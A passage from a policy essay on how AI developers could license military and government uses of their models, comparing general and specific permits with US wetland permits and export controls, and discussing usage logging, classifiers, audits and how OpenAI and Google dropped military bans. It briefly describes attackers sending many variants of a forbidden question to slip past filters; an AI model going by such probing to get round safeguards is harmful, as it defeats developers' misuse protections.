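Applicants wait longer when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, even though a manager may see this as a sign that the office is well run. Hiring a second reviewer who works at the same speed would cut the average wait from two weeks to less than one working day, although each reviewer would then be idle for about half the week. Depending on v, the second salary may not be worth paying. It almost certainly is for a ministry defending its network, but probably not for translation.

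A general licence can also shorten the queue for other applicants. If 1.5 of the 9.5 weekly requests are for translation, licensing translation would cut the average wait for the other eight to half a week. The break-even formula leaves out this benefit, so it understates the case for licensing simple uses when reviewers are overloaded. However, the remaining requests would be harder, and if the reviewer could decide only nine of them a week, the average wait would be one week.

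Too little capacity can cause delays even when fewer requests come in. American export licences took much longer in 2025 than in 2023, although officials decided fewer of them.

Applicants sometimes pay for extra review capacity. Under a 2000 law, utilities, gas companies and railways can give the US Army Corps of Engineers money to speed up its reviews of their projects. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2025) counted 23 such agreements, which had funded reviews for more than 3,600 permits since fiscal 2017. The reviews must follow the ordinary procedure, and an official who ranks at least one level above the usual decision-maker and is not paid with the applicant's money must approve each decision. The Corps must also make sure that other applicants do not wait longer. It says in its annual report that they do not, but GAO points out that the report does not explain why.

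A defence ministry could pay an AI developer for an extra reviewer in the same way. Everyone would benefit if the reviewer also handled other customers' files when the ministry had none. The danger is that a reviewer whose job depends on one customer will find it hard to refuse it, and requiring a second signature only partly solves this.

### The evidence from wetland permits

The US Army Corps of Engineers is a useful test of general and specific licensing because it issues both kinds of permit for the same activity, filling in wetlands and streams. It expects its 57 nationwide permits, which are general permits, to cover more than 53,000 activities a year, an average of over 900 each, and about 31,700 of those activities to need no notice to the Corps.

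The best-known comparison, Sunding and Zilberman's *The Economics of Environmental Regulation by Licensing* (2002), found that the average applicant for an individual permit spent 788 days and $271,596, against 313 days and $28,915 for a nationwide permit. The dollar figures exclude the cost of redesigning the project or making up for the damage. Justice Antonin Scalia cited these figures in the 2006 Supreme Court case *Rapanos v. United States* as evidence of the burden federal regulation places on landowners.

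The individual permit thus took 475 days longer and cost about $243,000 more. Part of that gap comes from the projects themselves, which differ greatly between the two groups. The law allows general permits only for similar activities that do minimal damage, both individually and in total. A landowner who wants to shore up a short stretch of riverbank can often use one, while a company that wants to fill a marsh for a shopping centre cannot. If the Corps allowed the shopping centre under a general permit, the company might save some months, but it would still need more surveys, more engineers and longer negotiations than the landowner.

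A fairer comparison would look at similar projects on either side of the line between individual and nationwide permits. The closest thing to one is an official forecast in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), which estimates that the latest changes will move 123 activities a year from individual to nationwide permits and save applicants about $3.5 million, or roughly $28,000 per activity. That is only about an eighth of the gap in the older study. But the Corps took its cost figures from a 2001 analysis and adjusted them for inflation, and one commenter asked for new research.

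The two sides also measure from different starting dates. Sunding (2005), in *Response to "Environmental Regulations and the Housing Market"*, divides the 788 days into 383 for preparing the application and 405 between submission and decision. The Corps said at the time that an individual permit took 127 days on average. Sunding attributes most of the difference to a "completion game", in which months or years can pass before the Corps accepts that an application is complete and starts counting. The law professor Kim Diana Connolly defends the Corps in *Survey Says*, citing official averages of 104 days for individual permits and 15 for general ones in fiscal 1997, and customer surveys in which many applicants gave the agency top ratings.

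| Source | Individual permit | General permit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunding and Zilberman | 788 days, $271,596 | 313 days, $28,915 | Preparation and review |
| Corps, fiscal 1997, cited by Connolly | 104 days | 15 days | The Corps' own processing |
| U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, fiscal 2024 | 253 days, $21,157 to $42,314 | 55 days, $5,289 to $17,631 | Days from a complete application; applicant's costs in 2024 dollars |

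General permits are faster in every row and, where there are figures, cheaper, but the size of the advantage varies. By the Corps' figures, an individual permit took nearly seven times as long as a general permit in 1997 and less than five times as long in 2024, while both became much slower. The 55-day average for general permits covers only people who notified the Corps. If users who did not have to notify it are counted as waiting zero days, the average falls to about 22 days.

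For many projects the delay costs more than the paperwork. Sunding treats delay as postponing a project's benefits, so each year of delay costs the value of those benefits multiplied by the interest rate. At 10%, a project worth $10 million loses about $2,700 a day. The difference between 253 and 55 days would then cost about $540,000, many times the Corps' highest estimate for preparing an application. Delay can affect the value of a ministry's project differently. A translated manual is worth nearly as much next month, but a warning of tomorrow's attack is worth nothing the day after.

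Averages also hide differences between applicants. Biber and Ruhl observe that much of the expense of applying is fixed, which favours large firms and existing permit holders. An application that takes a defence ministry's legal department one morning might take a small university laboratory two weeks.

### What the money buys

Little of the benefit of individual review comes from outright refusals. In *Federalism in Wetlands Regulation*, Houck and Rolland (1995) report that the Corps processed 10,920 individual applications in fiscal 1994 and denied 98. They conclude that the system protects wetlands mainly through negotiated conditions. An AI developer that approves 99% of requests may therefore be reviewing them well, if its conditions change what customers do. If reviewers approve nearly everything and add only standard conditions, the developer could put those conditions in a general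 licence and save c and dv.

General permits can also change behaviour. The Corps argues that people make their projects smaller to qualify for the quicker route. A ministry might likewise leave private messages out of a translation project to avoid a ten-day wait, which would reduce h_G at no cost to the developer. This works only if the limits are clear and the specific licence is noticeably slower. The quicker route can also tempt users to split one large project into several small ones.

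Meeting a licence's conditions also costs money. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2024) describes two small road projects by the same federal office, which had to replace the wetland each one damaged. For a project in Yellowstone, the office bought $1,350 of credits from a company that restores wetlands in advance. For one near Olympic National Park, it spent about $205,000 creating a twelfth of an acre of wetland itself. The projects were not identical, but ready-made ways of meeting a condition are worth having. An AI developer that requires logs could supply the logging software so that each ministry doesn't have to build its own.

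Someone then has to check that users kept to the conditions. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026) examined 85 files on wetland replacement in three Corps districts. The Jacksonville district receives hundreds of monitoring reports a year and told GAO that it could not verify that every report had arrived. The St. Paul district had a team review all 135 of its larger replacement sites, and the team found that about three-quarters of those still under active monitoring were mostly or fully compliant. Individual permits need these checks too, which is why c in the formula includes following up. A developer that budgets only for the decision will underestimate the cost of specific licences.

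GAO found in 2024 that the Corps and the other agencies do not track their spending on overseeing replacement wetlands separately from their other spending. An AI developer could avoid that gap by having reviewers record their hours from the first request.

### When the ministry cannot wait

The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about models that stop in the middle of an operation, and a late permission can do the same damage. Three procedures can speed up approval, but users or reviewers can abuse each of them.

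With emergency approval, an on-call team decides first and finishes the review later, as in the 72-hour permission for the ministry's network test. The Corps does something similar when an emergency project might affect a historic site. It makes reasonable efforts to get comments from preservation officials and follows the usual procedure as far as time allows before deciding.

Applicants can abuse a fast track for emergencies by calling every request urgent. In the earlier example, with one reviewer and 9.5 requests a week, suppose two of those requests are emergencies and go straight to the front. They take about an eighth of a week on average, and the others take 2.5 weeks instead of two. If half of all applicants claim an emergency, the rest wait 3.8 weeks, which gives them a strong reason to claim one too. Once everyone does, all requests, including the real emergencies, take two weeks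 on average again.

The 72-hour limit helps prevent this if the ministry has to file a full application before it expires. The developer can also ask why the ministry could not have applied earlier, and count each customer's emergencies. A ministry that reports one every Friday afternoon is probably planning poorly or hoping that a tired reviewer will approve its request.

Under approval by default, a request succeeds if nobody answers by a deadline. Most users of a nationwide permit may start work if the Corps has not answered within 45 days of a complete notice. This gives officials a reason to hurry that an ordinary target does not. *The Time It Takes for Restoration* (2024) found that the Corps takes an average of 336 days to process proposals for new wetland-restoration banks, against a target of 225.

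But the deadline also means that requests can be approved simply because there are too few reviewers. With one reviewer and eight requests a week, about 2% of requests would still be undecided after two weeks. At 9.5 a week, the share would be about 37%. Default approval would shorten the queue, but only by letting some of those requests through unread. A customer with one dangerous request could also file twenty harmless ones beforehand to keep the reviewer busy. Reviewers can abuse the rule too, by letting the deadline pass on a case they would rather not sign or by declaring an application incomplete on the last day.

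The Corps excludes several kinds of work from default approval, including projects that might affect endangered species. Its failure to respond in time also never counts as a waiver of a permit's limits. An AI developer should be at least as strict. Default approval after five working days might suit a request to add a second language to a translation project, but not one involving exploits or targets.

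The fastest procedure lets the user act first and report afterwards. The Corps says it can issue permits after the fact for structures in navigable waters. Hospitals commonly use "break-glass" access, which lets staff open a restricted patient record in an emergency and triggers a check later. To allow this, an AI developer would have to build the override into its safeguards as well as its contract.

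Under this procedure, the user decides what is urgent and writes the only account of what happened. The report may be late or flattering, and reviewers tend to judge a decision by its outcome, so a reckless attack that happens to hit the right building may pass without comment. Refusing approval afterwards cannot undo an attack, so this procedure is suitable only for work that does little harm if the user was wrong.

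If intruders are already inside the ministry's network, for example, its staff should be able to search their own systems at once and report within 24 hours. The override could then lock until someone at the developer had read the report, so that the ministry could not use it every day without review. Running exploits on live systems should still require a call to the emergency team, since a mistake could shut down the network the staff are trying to save.

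For targeting, the ministry can ask for permission long before it needs it. It might apply in peacetime to use the model against missiles aimed at three named cities, with the permission taking effect only when a named commander declares an attack. The reviewers would have months to test the system and argue about conditions, and the commander would not have to wait. Removing the delay cuts the cost of the specific licence in the table from $540,000 to $340,000 per operation, compared with just over $1 million under a general licence. The emergency team would then handle only unforeseen operations.

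## What records each form leaves

Emergency approvals, default approvals and audits all rely on somebody checking the work later, which requires records. A permission is auditable if an outsider can establish what the licensor allowed, whom it allowed to do it, what they did, and whether they kept to the terms. The outsider might be a judge, a parliamentary committee, a journalist or an inspector general (an official who investigates a government department from within).

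Suppose a newspaper reports that the defence ministry has used an AI model to read thousands of people's private messages, and a parliamentary committee investigates. How much the committee can find out depends partly on the form of the permission.

| Form | What was allowed? | To whom? | What did they do? | Was it within the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket restriction | Nothing, under a published rule | Nobody | No record unless the developer monitors use | Any use at all is a breach |
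| General licence without notice | Published text | No list of users | Users' own files | Only if the committee already knows whom to ask |
| General licence with a notice condition | Published text | Register of users | Users' reports | The committee can compare reports with the text |
| Specific licence | Application, reasons and conditions, usually confidential | Named holder | Whatever records the conditions require | Easy to judge for anyone who can see the file |
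| Customer approval | A broad range of uses | Named customer | Little about any single use | Hard to judge, because the terms are so broad |
| Any-lawful-use clause | Whatever the law allows | The contracting department | The department's own files | Depends on legal opinions that may be secret |

The committee can read a general licence in a few minutes, but there may be no list of the people who relied on it. A specific licence names its holder, and a careful reviewer will have recorded the reasons and conditions, but outsiders rarely see any of this. The public learned which Chinese companies BIS had cleared to buy H200 chips only because a congressional committee released the names. Under either form, the committee needs records from the time of use to find out what the ministry did.

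### How sanctions and export officials check

Anyone who carries out a transaction under the rules of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) must keep full records, even under a general licence that requires no report. OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) confirmed that the retention period had risen from five years to ten on 12 March 2025. Steptoe's *OFAC extends recordkeeping requirement to 10 years* explains that Congress had lengthened the time limit for bringing sanctions cases, and OFAC wanted the records to last as long. If no report was required, OFAC still has to work out whom to ask for the records.

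Exporters register before using a British open general licence, so officials know whom to ask. Inspectors then visit firms and compare their shipments and paperwork with their licences. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 383 checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024, and gives grades for 362 of them. Most concern holders of open licences, though inspectors also check brokers and some firms with individual licences.

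| Type of check, 2025 | Graded checks | Fully compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 78 | 33% | 24% |
| Routine check | 224 | 37% | 18% |
| Revisit after an earlier failure | 60 | 63% | 8% |

Overall, inspectors graded about 18% of these checks non-compliant for significant errors, such as shipping goods or using destinations that the licence did not cover. They graded another 18% "not fully compliant" for repeated small mistakes or one serious mistake among several shipments. Inspectors concentrated on priority sites and followed intelligence, so the rate among all licence holders may well be lower. Still, without checks, a licensor would have assumed that nearly all these firms were following the terms. The unit sent 66 warning letters and suspended two exporters' licences for repeated breaches. The low failure rate on revisits suggests that a warning and a second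 visit are usually enough.

These inspections examine the exporter, so finding out what the buyer did with the goods requires a visit to the buyer. American exporters normally declare the licence or exception they are using when they file shipping data, and BIS staff search that data for suspicious deliveries. An officer then visits the buyer and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable, or unverified if the officer could not complete the check.

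The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) lists 676 such checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The 80% favourable rate is hard to interpret because the staff who chose the shipments kept no records of their analysis, and most of those the auditors interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's own guidelines for choosing. The rate may reflect honest buyers or the selection of easy cases. The State Department's separate checks on defence exports had much worse results, with just under a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 rated unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*.

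The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports, although most of those exports presumably needed no licence. Ninety-nine of the checks were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. In 13 other cases with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list that triggers extra screening of later applications. The bureau's managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software cannot send reminders. A developer that promises audits should therefore keep a record of its own checks as well as its customers' use.

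A specific licence can require more detailed records than the general rules do, but the holder may fail to keep them. Torres Trade Law describes a licence that required an affiliate of the American technology group Teledyne to record the date, customer and item serial number for each product demonstration in China. BIS alleged that the records were missing when it looked for them.

### What a developer can log

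Export authorities cannot watch a milling machine at work, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers processes every request and answer, and can store and automatically scan them all. In principle, this lets the developer find out what the user did, which export officials find hardest to establish.

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept requests and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, including those from most business customers whose data it previously did not keep. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look odd but harmless. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that the automated system flags,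 and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter.

Scanning every request with a classifier still leaves a lot of human work. Suppose the defence ministry sends a million requests a month, of which 100 break the terms of its licence. If the classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, reviewers receive about 1,090 flags, and about eleven in twelve are false alarms. Reading 1,090 conversations is feasible, unlike reading a million, but reviewers need to know the licence's terms to tell breaches from false alarms.

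Thirty days is also much shorter than OFAC's ten years. After that, the system deletes everything it has not flagged, unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it. A parliamentary committee that started work three months after the event would therefore find only flagged records and any kept for legal reasons. A developer could keep records of requests made under exceptions for longer, since they are a small share of the total, but it would have to protect them from spies, who would find them a very attractive target.

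Even a complete log covers only what passed through the model. The log of a translation project would show how many people wrote the messages, and so whether the ministry had exceeded a limit of 100, but not whether the ministry obtained the messages lawfully or whether an officer later used the translations to choose a target.

### Agreements not to keep data

Many customers do not want a supplier to keep their requests. OpenAI offers eligible customers "zero data retention", under which it keeps neither requests nor answers after processing them. Its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, so they can miss patterns that span several. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system meant to find such patterns without letting staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic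 requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The signal might prompt OpenAI to suspend a customer, but it would give an outside investigator very little to examine.

Under *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a plan Anthropic announced in September 2026, customers can instead store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. More than 100 organisations, including the largest American banks, helped design the plan.

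Sending the warning to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If somebody steals a bank employee's password, the bank wants to know, and its security staff are the right people to investigate. It works much less well when the customer is breaking the rules. If the ministry's translators were reading thousands of private messages on their minister's orders, the warning would go to the ministry.

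Federal contracts also limit what suppliers can do with their records. The GSA clause covers any record that exists because the government used the model and "reveals how the Government works", whether alone or in combination with other records, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Industry comments on the proposed clause included a request to exclude logs and metadata from the outputs that the government owns, according to Alston & Bird. The final text excludes some system-generated technical information, but a supplier would still be unwise to publish a chart of one agency's requests.

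### What is known about the Pentagon's systems

OpenAI has described its monitoring of classified work in more detail than Anthropic has. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, never on equipment in the field. It can run and update classifiers in the cloud, which it says will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

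That is much more than an export official learns about a buyer, but "verify" seems too strong. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on human control, and a classifier that recognises a request about targets cannot detect whether an officer later made a real decision or just pressed a button. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how long it keeps requests, who may read them, or whether anyone outside the company and the department can check its conclusions.

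Less is public about Anthropic. According to its usage policy, a safeguards team monitors use to enforce the rules, but that team may have received nothing from a classified version of Claude inside Palantir's environment. OpenAI, a competitor, claims that other developers reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It made this claim while explaining why its own contract was better, and outsiders cannot check it. Much of this no longer applies to the Pentagon, which by September was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

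Even the terms of these contracts are hard to establish. The news site The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and their later amendments. It received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Only OpenAI's contract for classified networks was among them.

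In one of the amendments, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had asked only for final documents and that none of those it received was marked as a draft. It also reports that a government lawyer confirmed the text as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI may well be right, since a department could easily release the wrong file, but even after a lawsuit and 400 pages of documents, the public still cannot be sure what the contract allowed.

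### Substitutes for the developer's own log

If the developer cannot read the ministry's requests, someone else has to read them, or the ministry has to report in a form that others can check. The table applies the four possible arrangements to three breaches: translators process messages from 5,000 people under a licence limited to 100, testers run an exploit on a contractor's network without its consent, and planners borrow a translator's account to rank targets.

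| Arrangement | Messages from 5,000 people | Exploit on the contractor's network | Targets ranked on a translator's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry keeps logs and opens them to an inspector general | Yes, by counting the writers | Yes, from the network addresses | Yes, if the inspector reads those sessions |
| Ministry reports monthly totals by category | Only if it counts people as well as pages | No, it would appear as one more test | No, it would appear as translation |
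| Developer's cleared staff work on site | Perhaps, if they see the files | Probably, if they help with the tests | Only if they work near the planners |
| Outside assessor examines a sample | Yes, if the sample includes that project | Yes, by comparing addresses with the licence | Only if the sample includes those sessions |

An inspector general already has security clearance and legal powers to demand documents. The Commerce audits show how useful these can be, since they found missing checks that the bureau's managers did not know about. But inspectors general normally ask whether officials followed the law and managed their programmes properly, not whether they followed a company's usage policy, so the contract would have to say that the inspector may also check use against the developer's terms. Inspectors general are also part of the government they inspect, and President Trump dismissed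 the Pentagon's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

The ministry could alter logs that it holds itself. As a simple protection, its system could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and send the developer only this code, which reveals nothing about the work. An inspector who later recomputed the code and got a different one would know that somebody had changed the log. This would not help if staff did the forbidden work on a system that kept no log.

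Monthly totals take the least work to compile and are the easiest to publish. They can show, for example, that translation has tripled since a war began, which would justify asking questions. But the ministry chooses the category for each piece of work, so any misclassification, accidental or deliberate, would carry over into the totals.

Cleared staff from the developer can notice things that no log contains, such as a planner who keeps asking the translators for a favour. OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon could do this, but their main job is to make the system useful to the customer, and secrecy law would prevent them from describing a classified breach in public. The developer should separate safety monitoring from customer support, so that a safety researcher who reports a problem does not depend on the customer's goodwill. The contract should also name the official who will receive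 such reports.

An outside assessor would work for neither side, although the government would still decide whether to grant the clearance. The two parties could choose the assessor together and split the cost, which avoids the weakness of FedRAMP's system, where the company under review pays. The assessor could report to the developer using the three ratings that BIS gives its end-use checks. "Unverified" is the most useful of the three, because a ministry that refused to show its files would not receive a clean result. The developer would learn whether to continue the licence, but nothing about targets or networks.

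Small random samples miss rare breaches, as they do in audits of customers' requests. If the assessor reads 300 of the ministry's 5,000 sessions in a year, the chance of finding at least one breach is about 95% when 50 sessions (1%) break the terms, but only about 27% when five sessions do. The assessor should therefore also read every session that an automated scan flags, and the scan can run inside the ministry's network.

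For translation, the ministry's own logs and an occasional sample should be enough. For network testing, the inspector needs to compare the addresses tested with those in the licence. For targeting, the developer could reasonably require both an outside assessor and cleared staff on site, since a log records what the model recommended but not how seriously an officer considered it.

### What to publish

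A developer can publish that an exception exists and what it covers without describing operations. For the network tests, it might state that a defence ministry may use the model from March to May 2027 to find and exploit flaws in its own systems, that exploits run on isolated copies unless an official approves otherwise, and that an inspector can read the logs. It would not identify the networks, the staff or the flaws. For missile defence, it could say that it has approved the use in advance without naming the cities.

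The British government similarly publishes its export licensing decisions every quarter and runs a searchable public database, but withholds what it considers commercially sensitive. In 2025 the quarterly figures came out about four and a half months late. The delay inconveniences researchers but gives current deals some protection. When the war in Gaza made the delay unacceptable to Parliament, officials began to publish extra figures on licences for Israel.

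Armed forces object that even a short entry tells an enemy what they can do. This objection is serious where the capability itself is secret, and a developer could then give the entry to a legislative committee in confidence. Congress has used this route for export licences. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes a law that requires yearly reports to congressional committees on licensing and end-use checks for companies on the Entity List. Exporters complain of delay, and in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters should weigh impact of new BIS licensing transparency law* (2025), a trade lawyer predicts that officials will take longer over any application they have to report.

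Agencies also tend to withhold more than they need to. At the bureau's request, the inspector general blacked out parts of the public audit on China, including the types of goods in the 23 checks that never took place, but left in the shipments' total value of $1.75 million. Developers also have a commercial reason to stay quiet, because news of a military exception can bring protests, as OpenAI's agreement did in March 2026.

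OpenAI published the main use terms of a contract for work on classified networks the day after reaching the agreement, so other developers will find it hard to argue that the wording of an exception must stay secret. But OpenAI chose which passages to release, and the argument over refusal rates is about a different document that it did not publish. A developer could avoid such arguments by publishing every term that governs use and having the outside assessor confirm that the published text matches the signed one.

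## How limits erode and what keeps them in place

Once a developer publishes its exceptions, outsiders can compare this year's text with last year's and see whether a limit is weakening. Each change may be small and will usually have had a reason. The longest public record of this kind comes from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which has reissued its nationwide permits for work in American wetlands roughly every five years since 1977.

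### Categories that grow at each renewal

General licences are the most exposed to gradual widening, because a licensor can enlarge a category for everybody by editing one document. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Corps of Engineers' Nationwide Permits Program* (January 2017) counts 15 nationwide permits in 1977 and 52 in 2017. There are now 57. The increase alone is weak evidence that limits have loosened. Some of the new permits cover work that few people would oppose, such as building fish ladders, and in 2000 the Corps tightened the rules by replacing one very broad permit with five narrower ones, which raised the count.

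Ten Army Corps of Engineers permits used to limit the damage from a project to half an acre of water and 300 feet of stream bed. The Corps removed the 300-foot limit and kept the half-acre one, according to its 2021 fact sheet. Circle of Blue's *In Trump Administration's Final-Days Deregulatory Push, Army Corps Reduces Stream Protections* gives the example of a stream six feet wide, where half an acre of bed is about 3,600 feet long, or twelve times the old limit. The length limit had been the stricter of the two in any stream narrower than about 73 feet, so removing it weakened protection for small streams but not for wider rivers.

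The Corps has also tightened some limits. Critics had long worried about permit 26, which let landowners fill headwaters and isolated wetlands, because nobody was monitoring the losses. The Corps cut its acreage in 1997 and abolished it in 2000. In 2012 it narrowed permit 21, for surface coal mining. According to the law firm Hunton, the new version covered at most half an acre and excluded "valley fills", in which mining companies fill whole valleys. A developers' group quoted in the 2017 briefing complained that eligibility had been "restricted, never relaxed". That claim was already doubtful, since the Corps expected its 2017 revisions to let about 492 more activities a year use a nationwide permit instead of an individual one. The 2026 revisions moved another 123. Both figures are under 1% of the yearly total, so few people would notice either change alone.

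### The argument over abuse

Lawyers who sue the Corps think it has strong reasons to keep widening its permits. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) argue in *General Permits*, a reply to Biber and Ruhl, that agencies such as the Corps "often abuse general permits". A general permit saves the Corps staff time and political trouble. Environmental groups can afford to challenge only a few, so most never come before a judge. Congress also left the Corps a lot of room by never defining the "minimal" harm that the law allows under a general permit. The lawyers' main example is permit 13, for sea walls and similar structures. It limits how much material a builder may place along the shore, but an engineer can waive that limit after finding in writing that the harm would be minimal.

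Biber and Ruhl include this test in their own scheme and would not defend a permit that failed it, and they warn that political resistance can lead an agency to use general permits to lower its standards. Sapp and colleagues say they do not object to this in theory. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether agencies will follow the theory when a looser permit would make their work easier.

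The critics' argument is stronger, although "abuse" is the kind of word a party to a lawsuit would choose, and the two lawyers among them worked for an organisation that was suing over permit 13 at the time. The Corps replies that without nationwide permits, landowners would apply for individual ones, which have no acreage limit, and might fill more wetland. This is plausible for a builder who shrinks a project to qualify for a nationwide permit, but the same reasoning would justify almost any limit the Corps chose.

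An AI developer has the same incentives. Widening a category saves reviewers' time and ends a large customer's complaints. Outsiders have even less chance of challenging the change, because no statute requires the developer to show that the harm is minimal.

### Small uses that add up

Even if every use stays within its limit, total use can grow far beyond what anybody assessed. General licences are the most exposed to this, particularly those without a notice condition, because the licensor cannot add up uses it doesn't know about.

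Oil and gas pipelines are the standard example. The Corps counts each place where a pipeline crosses a river or stream as a "single and complete project", so a pipeline with 200 crossings can use permit 12 two hundred times. If each crossing damaged a third of an acre, the pipeline would damage about 67 acres without exceeding a half-acre limit at any crossing. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits* (2016) describes a pipeline that received no environmental review of its own because only short stretches of it needed the Corps' permission.

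The Corps answers that its authority covers the water and not the land in between. That explains why it ignores most of a pipeline's route, but not why it doesn't add up the crossings. Courts have mostly sided with the Corps. Troutman Pepper Locke's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026) reports that the 2026 permits keep the same approach and that a lawsuit over the 2021 version of permit 12 was still pending.

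The defence ministry's draft translation licence has the same weakness, because its limit of 100 people applies to each month separately. The ministry could read the messages of 1,200 people in a year without exceeding it, and ten agencies of the same government, each with the same limit, could read those of 12,000, though no single month would look like mass surveillance. The developer would need a second limit that covered the whole government for the whole year.

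### Renewal out of habit

Customer approval is the most likely to be renewed without a fresh look, because the renewal usually checks whether the organisation is still secure and trustworthy, even though its uses may have changed completely. General licences can have the same problem. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Proposal To Reissue and Modify Nationwide Permits* (2020), a letter opposing that year's reissue, says that long sections of the Corps' environmental analyses were essentially identical from one permit to the next, although the activities varied widely.

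Some repetition is harmless, since the general condition of American wetlands is the same whichever permit the Army Corps of Engineers is considering. A more serious complaint is that none of the analyses considered what would happen if the Corps did not issue the permit. Renewing a permit without considering this assumes that it should be issued. The Corps included the coal mining permit in every reissue from 1982, often with changes, and in 2009 proposed to suspend it in Appalachia.

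### Stretched words and cited precedents

Under a blanket restriction, a developer can allow a sympathetic case only by deciding that the ban doesn't cover it, which makes blanket restrictions the most vulnerable to reinterpretation. A developer that bans "weapons" may conclude that a logistics system for an artillery unit is not a weapon, then that a map of enemy positions is not one either. An any-lawful-use clause has a similar weakness, because the customer's lawyers can stretch the meaning of "lawful".

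Rewording a permit does not always widen its scope. In 2026 the Corps added data centres to the examples of commercial building under permit 39. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, a press release from an environmental group, calls this a new shortcut. The Corps says that data centres already qualified and that the permit's scope is unchanged. The Corps is right about the text, but a company that was unsure whether it qualified is now more likely to try to use the permit.

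Specific licences and waivers are the most vulnerable to precedent, because the next applicant will cite the most generous approval, even if it was a mistake. ACUS's advice to rewrite a rule after many similar waivers makes sense when the waivers were sound, but it can also turn a run of lax approvals into the rule. Within months, the United States went from licensing exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to licensing the much stronger H200, although the President's decision probably mattered more than precedent.

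### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported two days later.

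OpenAI first said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer and more readable. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, then told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) quotes a fuller statement saying that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It had been unclear whether the old ban on military use allowed such work. An existing project thus became a reason to change the rule.

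OpenAI could have kept the ban and exempted defensive cybersecurity, which would have covered the DARPA project. Deleting the ban instead allowed much more. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the new wording put legality ahead of safety. In February 2026, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's all-lawful-purposes standard, with some limits, which fits her description.

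OpenAI's old ban may have been weaker in practice than its text suggested. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some American military personnel were apparently already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its list of AI applications that it would not pursue, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had set out in 2018. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* quotes the list, which included technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated "internationally acceptable norms". Google's new principles replace this blanket restriction with the company's own case-by-case judgement. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, says Google will stay consistent with widely accepted principles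 of international law and human rights, and will assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

Google publicly justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had published their own standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. The timing is suggestive but does not prove a motive. A year later, Google (2026) said that the updated principles still guided its work.

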